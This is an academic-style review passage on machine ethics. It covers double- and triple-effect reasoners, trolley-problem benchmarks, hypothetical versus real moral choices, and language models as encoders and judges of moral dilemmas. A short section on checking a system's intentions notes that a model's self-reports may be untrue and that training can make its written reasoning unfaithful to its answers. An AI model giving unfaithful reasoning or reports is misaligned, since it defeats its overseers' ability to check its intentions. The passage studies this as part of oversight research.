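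Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe triple effect as allowing harm as a means so long as the agent doesn't explicitly intend it. They add that their double-effect conditions already include triple effect, with the means condition, F4, as the extra requirement. Deleting F4 would permit the loop, but it would also permit the footbridge push, because F4 is the only condition the push fails in their simulation. Kamm's doctrine forbids the push, so deleting F4 doesn't turn their double-effect reasoner into a triple-effect reasoner, although that is the natural reading of their description. They might have noticed this if they had simulated the loop.

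One repair would be to have the program infer that an agent intends every step its plan needs. The pusher would then intend the collision, and the push would fail the intention condition, F3b. But turning the trolley in the loop case would fail too, because that plan also needs a collision. To get Kamm's pair of verdicts, somebody has to tell the program which collisions the agent acts in order to produce and which it merely counts on, as Pereira and Saptawijaya did with their labels. Liao doubts whether this distinction applies to the loop case, and a programmer who shares that doubt would not know which label to enter.

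### The drone that may not shield civilians

In the loop case, double effect fails because it conflicts with a popular intuition. Its failure in the drone dilemma of Bonnemains and colleagues is harder to dismiss because the verdict is bizarre. The drone can either block a missile that would harm civilians, and be destroyed in doing so, or carry on and destroy the missile launcher.

The program judges both options by three ethical frameworks. Under utilitarian ethics, with human lives ranked above goods, the drone may block the missile but may not carry on. Under deontological ethics, which here covers only whether a decision is bad in itself, it may do either. Under double effect, it may not block the missile. Whether it may carry on and let the missile hit depends on how the program compares harms with benefits, so on some comparisons it has no permissible option.

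Blocking the missile fails only the means condition. A different encoding could have avoided this, but the problem isn't limited to one encoding, since it also arises in the literature on human heroes. Defenders of double effect approve of the soldier who throws himself on a grenade, because they count his death as a side effect. Shelly Kagan replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that if somebody else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that person intended the harm to him as a means. The soldier's body shields others from the blast in both cases, so it's hard to see how the harm could be a means in one and a side effect in the other.

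Bonnemains and colleagues respond to the drone verdict by concluding that no single framework is good enough and that a machine should consult several. They don't say how the machine should choose when the frameworks disagree, as in this case, though they mention voting systems as something to look into.

The other response is to revise the doctrine. In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) accept that double effect can't account for self-sacrifice and propose an augmented version, DDE*. The main change is an exception to the means condition that lets an agent use a harm as a means if it knows that only it will suffer the bad effects.

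The word "itself" in the exception requires *de se* beliefs, which are beliefs that an agent has about itself as itself. A drone's program could contain the information that unit 7 is about to be destroyed, but not that the drone is unit 7. Govindarajulu and colleagues leave these beliefs out of the simplified logic for which they sketch a proof method in this paper, although they formalized the full version separately.

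Whether DDE* lets the drone block the missile depends on how we read the exception. Bonnemains and colleagues list three bad effects of blocking: the drone is destroyed, the launcher survives, and the factory remains under threat. On a literal reading, the exception doesn't apply, because the factory isn't part of the drone and so the bad effects are not confined to the agent. The drone still has to let the missile through. If the exception concerns only the harms that serve as means, then only the drone's destruction matters, and the drone may block the missile. The second reading is surely better, but a revision meant to permit self-sacrifice should permit this example without relying on a charitable reader. Testing the revision on the drone case would have exposed the ambiguity.

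### When is a revision more than a patch?

It is reasonable to change a principle after it fails. Scientists do it constantly, and reflective equilibrium depends on it. But people can miscount the evidence afterwards. Kamm knew the popular verdict on the loop when she devised triple effect, so her doctrine would have matched that verdict whether or not the doctrine was true, and the match is not evidence for it.

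If we count the loop as permissible, triple effect, understood as Kamm intends, gets all six of Pereira and Saptawijaya's cases right, while double effect gets five. The higher score is no evidence for triple effect over double effect, because the one case that separates them is the case that prompted the revision.

Triple effect and the rule about redirecting threats both permit the loop case, though the rule about threats needed no revision to do so. They differ over Collapse Bridge, which triple effect permits and the rule about threats forbids. If people do judge Collapse Bridge permissible, that favors triple effect, and Kamm didn't have to build that result into the principle. A revised principle should be compared with its rivals as well as with the principle it replaces.

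It should also recheck the old cases, because a change that fixes one verdict can break another. For example, the versions of triple effect described above all permit the loop, but they would also permit the footbridge push, which even the crudest rule in the table forbids.

A revised principle most needs to be tested on cases that played no part in the revision. New versions of the loop case aren't enough, for the same reason that ten switch cases are no better than one. Kamm's bombing case is a better test. An air force wants to destroy a munitions factory, which the enemy would normally rebuild at once. But the raid will also kill children nearby, and the enemy will be too grief-stricken to rebuild. Without those deaths the raid would be pointless, so the means test forbids it. Triple effect permits it, since the air force bombs because the grief will occur and not in order to cause it.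 If people who had never heard of the loop case mostly agreed with triple effect here, that would be evidence for it. If most of them were appalled, the doctrine would look more like an ad hoc fix for the loop case.

DDE* also makes predictions, and some of them look doubtful. It permits a heavy man to jump off the footbridge to stop the trolley, at least on the charitable reading. But it forbids the person next to him to push him, even if the heavy man is afraid to jump and begs to be pushed, because the exception covers only harm to the agent and makes no allowance for consent. We can't tell from the surveys whether people would agree. In Greene and colleagues' story, Joe is too light to stop the trolley himself, which rules out self-sacrifice.

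If one program flies ten drones and crashes one of them into the missile, DDE* gives no verdict until someone decides whether the program has sacrificed itself or one of the others. The human cases don't require this decision.

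## Are moral dilemmas a suitable test for a machine?

Harder cases and firmer verdicts would improve a suite of trolley problems only if dilemmas are a sensible way to test a machine. LaCroix (2022) argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that they usually aren't. His main example is the self-driving car, but he also lists papers that draw on Foot's trolley case, including work by Pereira and Saptawijaya, Berreby and colleagues, and Lindner and colleagues.

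### What a thought experiment is for

LaCroix borrows a simple account of thought experiments, in which someone describes a scenario, asks a question about it, works out an answer, and draws a conclusion about some target. The target is often outside the story. Foot's was abortion, and LaCroix thinks the trolley was useful to her because people have fewer fixed opinions about trolleys than about abortion.

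The conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because it is conditional on people's intuitions. Most people would turn the trolley but not push the man, and a philosopher proposes a principle to explain the difference. As LaCroix puts it, if your intuitions are roughly these, then this principle explains why. Someone with different intuitions has neither made a mistake nor refuted the principle.

LaCroix makes the same point about a famous argument about knowledge. Suppose someone reads the right time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. The belief is true and justified, but most philosophers would not call it knowledge, and they usually conclude that knowledge must be more than justified true belief. LaCroix says such stories show only that many philosophers share an intuition. In his view, if all philosophers had defined knowledge as justified true belief and kept that definition,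 the same stories would be examples of knowledge.

A benchmark consists of a dataset and a metric, such as a collection of labelled photographs and the share of labels that a program gets right. LaCroix objects that a dilemma has no correct label. The main Moral Machine study used a website to gather nearly 40 million data points on imaginary car accidents. A month after publishing it, three of its authors proposed using data like these to automate ethical decisions by a kind of vote. A car that did well by this standard would agree with the website's visitors, but LaCroix calls it a category mistake to treat that agreement as a measure of how ethical the car is.

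LaCroix expects harm to come from forgetting the difference between survey answers and moral facts. Researchers use the answers as a proxy for the facts, the field adopts the proxy as its standard, and eventually a company can call its car ethical because it does well on trolley problems. LaCroix calls the consequences "potentially catastrophic" in his abstract, but in the body of the paper he describes a field gradually losing sight of what it is measuring.

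He does allow researchers to use dilemmas to measure social acceptability, if they say that this is what they are measuring. In a footnote, he adds that dilemmas could serve as a validation tool if philosophers had established utilitarianism as the correct theory.

Although LaCroix doesn't say so, that footnote implies that a designer can adopt double effect as a specification without proving it true. The doctrine then determines the answers, and a set of trolley problems can test whether the program follows it. By this standard, the program should forbid turning the trolley in the loop case, whatever most people think. LaCroix's argument doesn't rule out this kind of verification. He objects to the further claim that a program with the right answers is therefore ethical.

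The footnote also undermines his boldest statement, that moral dilemmas have no right answer by design. If establishing utilitarianism would give them right answers, the problem is that we don't yet have an agreed theory. Philosophers also argue as if the answers could be right or wrong, as Thomson did when she changed her mind about the bystander. But to show that a trolley suite can't certify anything, LaCroix needs only the weaker claim that nobody can yet write the answer key for the switch and footbridge cases.

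### Can anyone benchmark ethics?

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) go further and argue that a benchmark for ethics is impossible. A benchmark needs a ground truth, so anyone who builds one for ethics assumes that moral facts exist and that we can discover them. Many philosophers deny this. Emotivists think that moral claims express attitudes, and error theorists think that all moral claims are false. On either view, no moral fact could make the label on a dilemma correct.

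They consider the objection that a program can learn to tell pictures of unicorns from pictures of zebras, even though unicorns don't exist. They reply that the pictures are real and people agree on what a unicorn looks like. The labels on a set of dilemmas would at best record preferences or social conventions rather than what is ethical.

Ordinary benchmarks also contain wrong labels, and LaCroix and Luccioni cite an average error rate of 3.3 percent in commonly used datasets. But someone who doubts that a photograph shows an apple can look at it again, while doubts about the verdict in the footbridge case can only lead them to consult more people or consider more arguments.

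Their other argument against benchmarks applies even if moral facts exist. A machine in the real world will meet situations that no dataset contains, and the rare ones may matter most. This is true, and it means that passing a benchmark doesn't guarantee the machine will handle those situations well. But it doesn't make benchmarking impossible. A driving test covers only a few miles of road and still catches people who can't drive.

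LaCroix and Luccioni's practical advice is easier to accept. They want researchers to talk about values instead of ethics, because they would then have to say which values they mean and whose. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord could then make a modest but true claim, roughly that their program agrees on two cases with a large majority of about 2,600 volunteers, most of them American.

### Cake or death

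Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues (2018), in *Cake, death, and trolleys*, defend some dilemmas as benchmarks. Seven of them were master's students at the University of Bergen, working with Louise Dennis and Marija Slavkovik, who later co-wrote *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*. They distinguish three kinds of dilemma:

- Moral philosophy dilemmas are the familiar ones, such as the switch case. Bjørgen and colleagues call these "less interesting" as benchmarks, because nobody expects an AI system to compare ethical theories.
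- Common sense dilemmas are easy for people but not for machines. In their example, a system must choose between baking its user a cake and killing the user.
- Machine ethics dilemmas arise only when a machine is making the decision. Terrorists have driven lorries into crowds, so a lorry might be designed to take control from a driver who steers at people. But then robbers could stop any lorry by standing in front of it.

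LaCroix and Luccioni cite this paper as an example of using trolley problems as benchmarks, which is only partly fair. Its conclusion says that philosophical dilemmas can demonstrate a system's advanced abilities, but its main proposal concerns the other two kinds.

The choice between cake and death is hardly a dilemma in the ordinary sense, so LaCroix's objection doesn't apply to it. It has a right answer, which people can know without settling the nature of morality. The lorry case is less useful as a test because, although a system's choice may show what information it uses and what it gives priority to, testers would still have to argue about whether it chose well.

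Bjørgen and colleagues also built a prototype of a public, searchable repository where researchers could store dilemmas in both prose and formal versions. Each entry has nine fields, including the text, the possible actions and the logic. There is no field for the expected verdict, so the repository is a dataset without a metric by LaCroix's definition.

Bjørgen and colleagues' own example shows how hard it would be to add a metric. A self-driving car is carrying Sarah towards a narrow tunnel when a child falls in front of the entrance. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill Sarah. They describe each action by eight yes-or-no features. Hitting the child has two of them, since it harms a person and overrides Sarah's autonomy. Swerving has three, since it harms the car's owner, damages property and overrides her autonomy. A program that chose the action with fewer features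 would hit the child, because swerving also damages the car. Bjørgen and colleagues don't recommend counting, and leave the weighting of the features to an ethical theory.

### Why make the cases so artificial?

Defenders of trolley cases can reply that the cases leave out detail on purpose, as laboratory experiments do. Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, call the cases "high-contrast cognitive probes". They are interested in the contrast between the switch and the footbridge and what it reveals about how people think. They compare the cases to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, and which nobody criticizes for failing to predict how good a person's eyesight is.

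Bonnemains and colleagues make a more modest case for dilemmas. LaCroix quotes them as saying it seems legitimate to use some classic dilemmas as a starting point for designing automated judgement. He presents this as an argument for benchmarks, but it falls well short of claiming that dilemmas can certify a machine.

The laboratory defence suits programs fairly well. A programmer can change one fact and hold everything else fixed, whereas a psychologist who changes one detail of a story can't stop readers from imagining other changes. If a reasoner permits Man-in-front and forbids Loop Track, and the encodings differ only in the role of the man, then the means test must explain the different verdicts. This is informative even if nobody knows which verdicts are right.

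A laboratory result may not hold outside the laboratory, because a factor may have a different effect when combined with others. In the ratings Greene and colleagues collected, the effect of intention depended on personal force. A study that left out personal force would have missed most of the gap between harm as a means and harm as a side effect.

### What the stories take for granted

LaCroix and Luccioni's version of the switch case tells the reader that there are "two (and only two) options" and that each is "guaranteed" to kill. Trolley cases generally stipulate that:

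- the outcomes are certain
- there are exactly two options
- the agent knows how many people are in danger and where they are
- there is a single moment of choice
- the agent had no duty to prevent the danger.

Deciding how to weigh risks is one of the hardest parts of moral reasoning, and the standard switch case can't test it because both outcomes are certain. Every lorry journey, for example, has some small chance of killing someone. If a program counts a death as −1, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's does, and treats every possible death as certain, it will forbid delivering groceries by lorry. If it ignores every death that isn't certain, it will let the lorry speed past a school. A usable program needs a rule somewhere in between.

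A dilemma with only two options does not test the duty to look for a less harmful alternative. A real car might brake, sound its horn or swerve in either direction. A reasoner that accepts the first permissible option it finds could do needless harm in that situation and still pass a suite of two-option cases. Bjørgen and colleagues also assume two possible actions when they formalize dilemmas.

On whether the facts are known, LaCroix recounts the death of Elaine Herzberg. A self-driving car hit her in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she walked her bicycle in the street. The car's system apparently classified her as a vehicle, a person and another object at different moments. A double-effect reasoner in the car would have received a different encoding each time, and it could have reasoned correctly from each one.

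The single moment of choice is also misleading, because a bystander at a switch decides once, for one trolley, while the designers of a car choose a policy that determines in advance how thousands of cars will behave. A policy can be unfair even when each decision made under it looks acceptable. Suppose a hospital robot must delay one patient to save five others a longer wait. That may be acceptable once, but if the robot delays the same patient every day for a month, she has a complaint that none of the four conditions of double effect covers.

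In a trolley case, nobody at the scene is to blame for the danger. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) distinguishes goals that a system must satisfy continuously, such as avoiding collisions, from goals that it completes and sets aside, such as parking. Once a trolley-style accident is unavoidable, the car is about to fail at the first kind of goal. A test that starts there can't show whether the car was speeding or did nothing wrong, and it doesn't credit a car that would have avoided the situation.

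Still, the underlying trade-offs are real. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) accepts the common criticism that trolley cases lack realism, citing Bauman and colleagues (2014). But he points out that a company may close one unit to save the rest, and that doctors practising triage in effect decide who is likely to live. A machine that reasons by double effect might well be useful in such cases. But people who face them also have to estimate the numbers and look for other options, and the standard suite tests neither skill.

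### Do people do what they say they would do?

The expected verdicts in test suites of trolley problems come largely from people judging imaginary events. If the same people would choose differently in a real emergency, it is less clear what a program has matched by giving the expected verdicts.

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared students' answers to hypothetical dilemmas with their behavior in a staged one. Students first rated ten imaginary dilemmas online. A week or two later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time and saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter told each student that the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse actually received a shock. Another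 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

Of the students who faced the cages, 16 percent did not press the button, compared with 34 percent of those who only read about the choice. Students facing the real choice were therefore more willing to sacrifice one for five. But in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford cite their own earlier experiment, which found the reverse. Its participants could click a switch to save five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal, but one other child would then lose a meal.

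| What was at stake | Said they would act | Acted |
|---|---|---|
| A shock to five mice or to one | 66% | 84% |
| Meals for five children or for one, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Meals for five children or for one, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

Bostyn and colleagues also tested whether students' ratings of the ten imaginary dilemmas predicted their choice. Students who were more willing to sacrifice one for several in the imaginary cases were more likely to say they would press the button in the mouse story, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (1 means no relationship). Among students who faced the real cages, the odds ratio was 1.35, which could easily be due to chance. The ratings did predict how quickly students pressed the button and how much they doubted their decision afterwards.

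Critics found several weaknesses in the study. In *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*, Evans and Brandt (2019) found no significant difference between the two odds ratios. The study had only a 46 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. Plunkett and Greene combined the students' ratings in a different way and got a result for the real choice that just missed the usual threshold for significance. They concluded that the data provided no evidence against a relationship and no strong evidence for one.

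Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded in their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, that the study could not show whether the two relationships differed. They defended the rest, noting that the group facing the cages was large enough to give a 97 percent chance of detecting a relationship as strong as the other group's. They still held that imaginary dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour.

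Many of the students in the real version evidently suspected that the mice were safe. At the debriefing, they said that on average they had been 55 percent sure that no shock would be given. They may have exaggerated their scepticism, since by then they knew the truth. They also reported a lot of discomfort, and Bostyn and colleagues found that adjusting for scepticism did not change the results.

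A later project removed that doubt by using real shocks. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants in two studies decided whether a painful electric shock would go to two people or to a third person instead. Their answers to imaginary dilemmas did predict their decisions. The prediction was moderate according to the paper's abstract, but Bostyn calls the link "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, an essay for general readers.

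After watching the first round of shocks, everyone in this experiment faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Others gave reasons that counting victims would not capture, such as that the two people at least had each other. The published double-effect reasoners would have given the same verdict both times unless someone had added the first round to the encoding, along with a rule that made it relevant.

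Dickinson's study, which used money instead of pain, recruited 301 people who had answered imaginary trolley questions four or five years earlier and gave them trolley problems in which other participants' $1 bonuses were at stake. Their earlier answers predicted some of their new choices, including whether they consistently chose to destroy as few bonuses as possible. The link was surprisingly durable, but losing a dollar is much less serious than losing a life.

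These experiments suggest that people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas only weakly predict what they do in real ones. A double-effect reasoner has no such gap, because the same encoding produces the same verdict whether or not the trolley is real. Most Chinese participants in the meals experiment said they would act, but slightly fewer than half did, so an answer key set by majority vote would depend on whether it counted what people said or what they did.

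The problem is clearer in the footbridge case. In another experiment with the orphanage meals, Colman and colleagues let some participants save the five by dragging a photo of the single child into the path of the threat. Significantly fewer people judged this permissible than the switch version. But the researchers found no significant difference in how many people acted in the two versions, though they add that this doesn't prove there was none. A program fitted to what people judge permissible should treat the two cases differently, while one fitted to what they do might not need to.

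People's judgements are probably a better target than their behaviour, since people often fall short of their own standards. But a designer who models judgements cannot then claim that the program behaves as people do.

### Regression tests, counterexamples and certificates

Developers rerun a regression test whenever they change a program, to check that what used to work still works. Trolley cases make good regression tests. If a reasoner forbade the footbridge push last week and permits it today, somebody should find out why. The developers don't need to know that forbidding the push is correct, only that they didn't mean to change the verdict. Such a test would have helped anyone who deleted F4 from Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's conditions hoping to get triple effect.

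A dilemma can also serve as a counterexample, as it does in philosophy. One clearly wrong verdict is enough to show that a definition, or the encoding it relies on, needs work. The best cases have obvious answers, like cake or death, rather than disputed ones, like the footbridge, because a counterexample is only as strong as people's confidence in the right answer. Under Lindner and colleagues' definitions, for example, killing five people to save one becomes permissible if ten people are having lunch nearby, and no survey is needed to see that this is wrong.

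A dilemma must meet much stricter conditions if it is used to certify a machine. The tester would have to know the right answer and have some reason to think that a machine that gets this case right will get others right. The switch and footbridge cases meet neither condition well, because their answers are disputed and their stipulations remove most of what makes real decisions difficult. Cases with clear answers meet only the first condition. For example, every robot should prefer baking a cake to killing its user, but the owner of a robot that reliably does so cannot infer from this that it can be trusted near a road.

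## What must a reasoner be told before it can judge a situation nobody described in advance?

In the published tests, a person finished describing the situation before each program started work. A robot in a care home has nobody to do this, so something has to turn the pixels and sound from its cameras and microphones into an encoding of the situation. According to Dennis and colleagues, many potential users care less about dilemmas than about basic competence, such as whether a household robot would drop its current task to stop a child falling down the stairs. To do that, the robot first has to notice that the child and the stairs matter.

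The writer of a test case has already picked out most of what matters. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) describes how writers of such cases cut irrelevant details, use loaded words such as "steal" or "save", and end with a forced choice. Readers also assume that a story mentions things for a reason. A designer can't simply give a robot a list of what to look for. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) suggests that it may be impossible to determine in advance which context a moral decision will need.

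### A fall at three in the morning

Suppose a care robot is checking rooms at night when it hears a thud and a cry from Mr Haas's room. Mrs Lund has fallen asleep in her wheelchair in the corridor with the brakes on, and the robot can't get past. It has no arm to release the brakes, but it can wake her and ask her to move. To ask a double-effect reasoner whether it may do so, the robot would have to settle several things:

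- What has happened? The cry could have come from Mr Haas's television. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that their formalization has no way to handle uncertainty, so a robot that is 70 percent sure of a fall would have to enter it as true or leave it out.
- What can the robot do? It might be able to page the night nurse or go round through the dining room. A planner can combine the actions on its list in new ways, but it can't consider an action that isn't on the list.
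- What will happen if it speaks? Mrs Lund might wake up and move, or she might panic and try to stand.
- Is waking her a harm?
- What is the robot trying to do? A minute ago its goal was to finish its round, so it needs a rule for when helping someone takes priority.

Lindner and colleagues' definitions, which forbid any plan that uses a harmful fact as a means, show how much can depend on one of these answers. Suppose two designers agree on almost everything. Mr Haas is either on the floor (−5) or helped (5), and the corridor is either blocked or clear (0 each). The action "wake" makes Mrs Lund awake, after which she moves and the corridor is clear. The action "drive" gets help to Mr Haas if the corridor is clear. Both actions are neutral in themselves, and the goal is for Mr Haas to be helped. The designers disagree only about Mrs Lund's sleep:

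| | First encoding | Second encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs Lund asleep | 1 | 0 |
| Mrs Lund awake | −1 | 0 |
| Is a harmful fact a means to the goal? | Yes: if she stays asleep, the corridor stays blocked | No: the description contains no harm that the plan causes |
| Final total | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 |
| Verdict on waking her | Forbidden | Permitted |

Both encodings are reasonable. The first designer has read in Mrs Lund's care plan that broken nights leave her confused the next day. The second has a list of harms that covers injury, pain and distress, and sees no reason to add being awake at three in the morning. The two encodings contain the same events and causes, unlike the two readings of the footbridge case.

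Most people would probably prefer the second verdict, although the first encoding includes more of the facts. The designer could fix the first encoding by ignoring harms below a certain size, but someone would have to choose that size. Adding the nurse to the list of options wouldn't change either verdict, because the definitions apply to each plan separately. Even if she could reach Mr Haas in thirty seconds by another door, the second encoding would still permit the robot to wake Mrs Lund.

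### What does the machine intend?

The two self-driving cars that hit a dog differ only in their intentions, so a checker can't judge them by their actions alone. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore set a "gray box" requirement that a checker be able to establish the system's intentions and prohibited actions at any moment.

The name "gray box" places a system between a black box and a white box. A black box only takes in sensor readings and produces actions, so nobody can check it for compliance with double effect. Its designers could have it report its intentions in words, but then the checker would have to trust that the reports were true. A white box can be checked, at least in theory, because all its beliefs and intentions are open to inspection. A gray box reveals just enough information for the check.

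A reasoner can't tell what a system intends from its values alone. Winning a million dollars has high utility, but most rational agents don't intend to do it, because they don't expect to succeed. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord think an intention depends at least on utility and the perceived chance of success, but they leave open how these combine.

A planner is the easiest case because it receives an explicit goal and searches for actions that achieve it, so the goal can serve as its intention. But the checker also needs to know which effects are means, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's sketch for planners identifies them badly. It counts one effect as a means to another if some action in the plan requires the first effect and a later action produces the second. Suppose the corridor is clear but the robot wakes Mrs Lund anyway, offers her a glass of water, and then helps Mr Haas. Offering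 the water requires her to be awake, so the sketch counts waking her as a means of helping him.

The sketch also fails in the opposite direction. A plan with one action has no later action, so nothing in it can count as a means. The footbridge push is such a plan, so it would pass the condition that is supposed to forbid it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the sketch preliminary, but running it on their own second case would have exposed the problem.

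It is less clear what a reward-maximising learner intends, since its only built-in aim is to collect reward. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest describing its states with separate variables, so that good and bad effects can be told apart, and adding explicit goal states. The checker can then read the learner's goals, but only as the designers have stated them. The car that has learned to like killing dogs presumably has the same official goal as the other car, to get its passengers home safely, so a checker that reads only the official goals would approve both.

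To identify a language model's intentions, a checker could read the instructions in its prompt, the reasoning it writes before answering, or its reply when asked what it intends. The instructions show only what the user wants, and the reply has the honesty problem again. The written reasoning looks more promising, but training can weaken its connection to the answer. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model to argue about moral dilemmas. The overlap in wording between its reasoning and its answers fell by 35 percent when they applied the training only to the answers, and rose by 4 percent when they applied it to both. They caution that shared wording doesn't prove that the reasoning is faithful. Nobody seems to have tested any of these three as the intention input of a double-effect reasoner.

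### Can a language model write the encoding?

Language models are an obvious way to turn a description of a situation into a formal representation. *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (2024) used GPT-3.5 to translate both moral principles and generated facts into Prolog, a logic-programming language, so that a solver could check the explanations.

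Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, tested a similar arrangement on 103 short reasoning problems, 47 of them typical of bioethics. Each problem has a premise, a conclusion and an explanation in English. A language model translates all three into logic, and a theorem prover checks whether the conclusion follows. If it doesn't, the model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times. The best combination, GPT-4o with a simple logic of obligation and permission, succeeded on 80 of the 103 problems. In some failures, the model's formulas broke the rules of the formal language, which happened more often with the more elaborate moral logics.

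A successful proof shows that the conclusion follows from the formulas, but the formulas may not mean the same as the English, so the 22 percent figure is not an error rate for encoding. The model can also add whatever the proof was missing. In one problem, a patient severely confused by fever refuses a simple treatment that would save his life, and the conclusion to be proved is that you ought to treat him. After the first proof failed, GPT-4o added a rule to the effect that you ought to treat when the benefit is the main consideration and the reason against treating no longer applies.

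That is a sensible way to complete an explanation, but it adjusts the premises until they yield a conclusion that somebody supplied in advance. A designer can fit a trolley encoding to its expected verdict in the same way. Nobody has given the robot in the corridor a conclusion to work towards.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues needed dilemmas to train their model on, so they had a larger model, Gemma-4 31B, extract them from four nineteenth-century novels. It wrote each dilemma as a premise P and two duties, D₁ and D₂. The Z3 solver then checked that P is compatible with each duty alone but not with both together. Of the 185 candidates, 156 (84 percent) passed.

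The same check would work on the night-time fall. Let P be "the robot reaches Mr Haas only if it wakes Mrs Lund", D₁ "reach Mr Haas" and D₂ "do not wake Mrs Lund". The robot can fulfil either duty but not both, so the dilemma passes. It would also pass if the model had left out the route through the dining room, even though the robot could then fulfil both duties and there would be no dilemma. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that the solver checks the encoding and not the story. The encoding also treats both duties as absolute, so it can't express that Mr Haas's fall matters more than Mrs Lund's sleep.

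Neither success rate measures how often the formal version matches the text, which is the number a designer would need most. The two projects were not trying to produce an encoding for double effect, with a causal model and a goal, and there seem to be no published error rates for that task.

The closest evidence is a side remark by Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*. They had GPT-4 write dilemmas in which a harm was either a means or a side effect, but it could not reliably keep the two apart, so they had to split the task into two stages and supervise the first themselves. The best models are now far ahead of GPT-4 and may well do better, but somebody would have to test them. The test would also need repeating because, as Dennis and colleagues point out, frequent updates to language models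 make results hard to reproduce.

### Language models as judges of means and side effects

Fränken and colleagues then used the dilemmas to test whether models judge means and side effects differently. They produced 50 scenarios with eight versions each. The versions varied in whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent acted or failed to act. For ten of the scenarios, 100 people rated how permissible the behaviour was and whether the agent intended the harm. GPT-4 and Claude 2 rated the same items.

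People rated harm as less permissible and more intended when it was a means. The estimated effect on permissibility was fairly small, at −0.09, compared with −0.24 for harm that was avoidable. Both models showed the same two patterns, and their ratings correlated with people's. The two models' ratings correlated more strongly with each other for permissibility (0.63) than for intention (0.30), which makes it harder to rely on a model to fill in the intention part of an encoding.

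The wording of the items may have helped. In one story, an architect called Noor renovates a park, which deprives residents of it for a while. The "means" version says that the renovation requires this "as a means to" improving the facilities. But the facilities would improve just as much if nobody had wanted to use the park that summer, so the residents' loss is only a side effect by Thomson's vanishing-person test. On items like this, a model or a person could give the expected pattern by reacting to the phrase, without working out what causes what.

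Other researchers use the trolley cases themselves. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that models reproduce the familiar contrast between the lever and the footbridge. Models have no bodily aversion to pushing people, so the paper attributes the contrast to how human cultures describe personal force, possibly reinforced by safety training. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five leading models and found that they disagreed about the footbridge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the push impermissible because it uses the stranger as a "mere means", which is the standard reason and one the model could have learned from a textbook.

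Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, giving 14 models 27 trolley scenarios, each framed by ten moral philosophies in turn. They report significant variability across the 3,780 decisions they collected. That works out to one decision per combination, so they could not see how often a model would contradict itself if asked the same question again.

### What if the model has already read the answers?

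The switch and footbridge cases appear in philosophy books, lecture notes and many online arguments, usually with the standard verdicts. A language model trained on this material can repeat the verdicts without applying any principle. A symbolic reasoner has no training data, but its designers have read the same books, so held-out cases matter for both.

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) replicates an earlier study using its prompt, which begins "You know the Trolley Problem" and never describes the tracks. The replication also adds a version that describes the situation without naming it, because the name might trigger a default answer learned in training.

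*R.U.Psycho?* (2025) disguised the problem further by retelling it as an air crash with the same structure. Most models gave answers inconsistent with their answers to the original. In the ordinary trolley story, some models called diverting the trolley permissible but didn't divert it, and others called it impermissible but diverted it anyway. The first mismatch isn't a contradiction, since nobody has to do everything that is permissible, but the second is harder to excuse.

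In their first experiment, Kilov and colleagues had six language models and members of the public answer questions about 12 published vignettes, and 590 assessors compared the answers in pairs. Four of the models beat the human answers at identifying what mattered morally, and no model did significantly worse than people on any question. The second experiment used 12 new vignettes, which had less loaded language and hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. This time, three of the six models did significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered. The lowest-scoring, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an estimate of −0.35 on a log-odds scale, meaning its answer would beat the human one about 41 percent of the time.

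This reversal suggests that the models had seen the published vignettes before, but it doesn't prove it. The new vignettes differed in several ways at once, so the extra irrelevant detail might explain the whole drop. Once the relevant features were identified, the models' reasons and conclusions were about as good as people's. The models were weak at choosing what to include in the description, which is the encoder's job.

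### More recent and more optimistic results

Newer models seem to cope better with clutter. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,000 cases, both clean and with irrelevant details, emotional stories or unrelated chat added. The distractions changed how many morally relevant features the models listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. The study relies on earlier evidence that models do well on clean cases and tests only whether their answers stay stable, so a model that left Mrs Lund's sleep off every list would pass.

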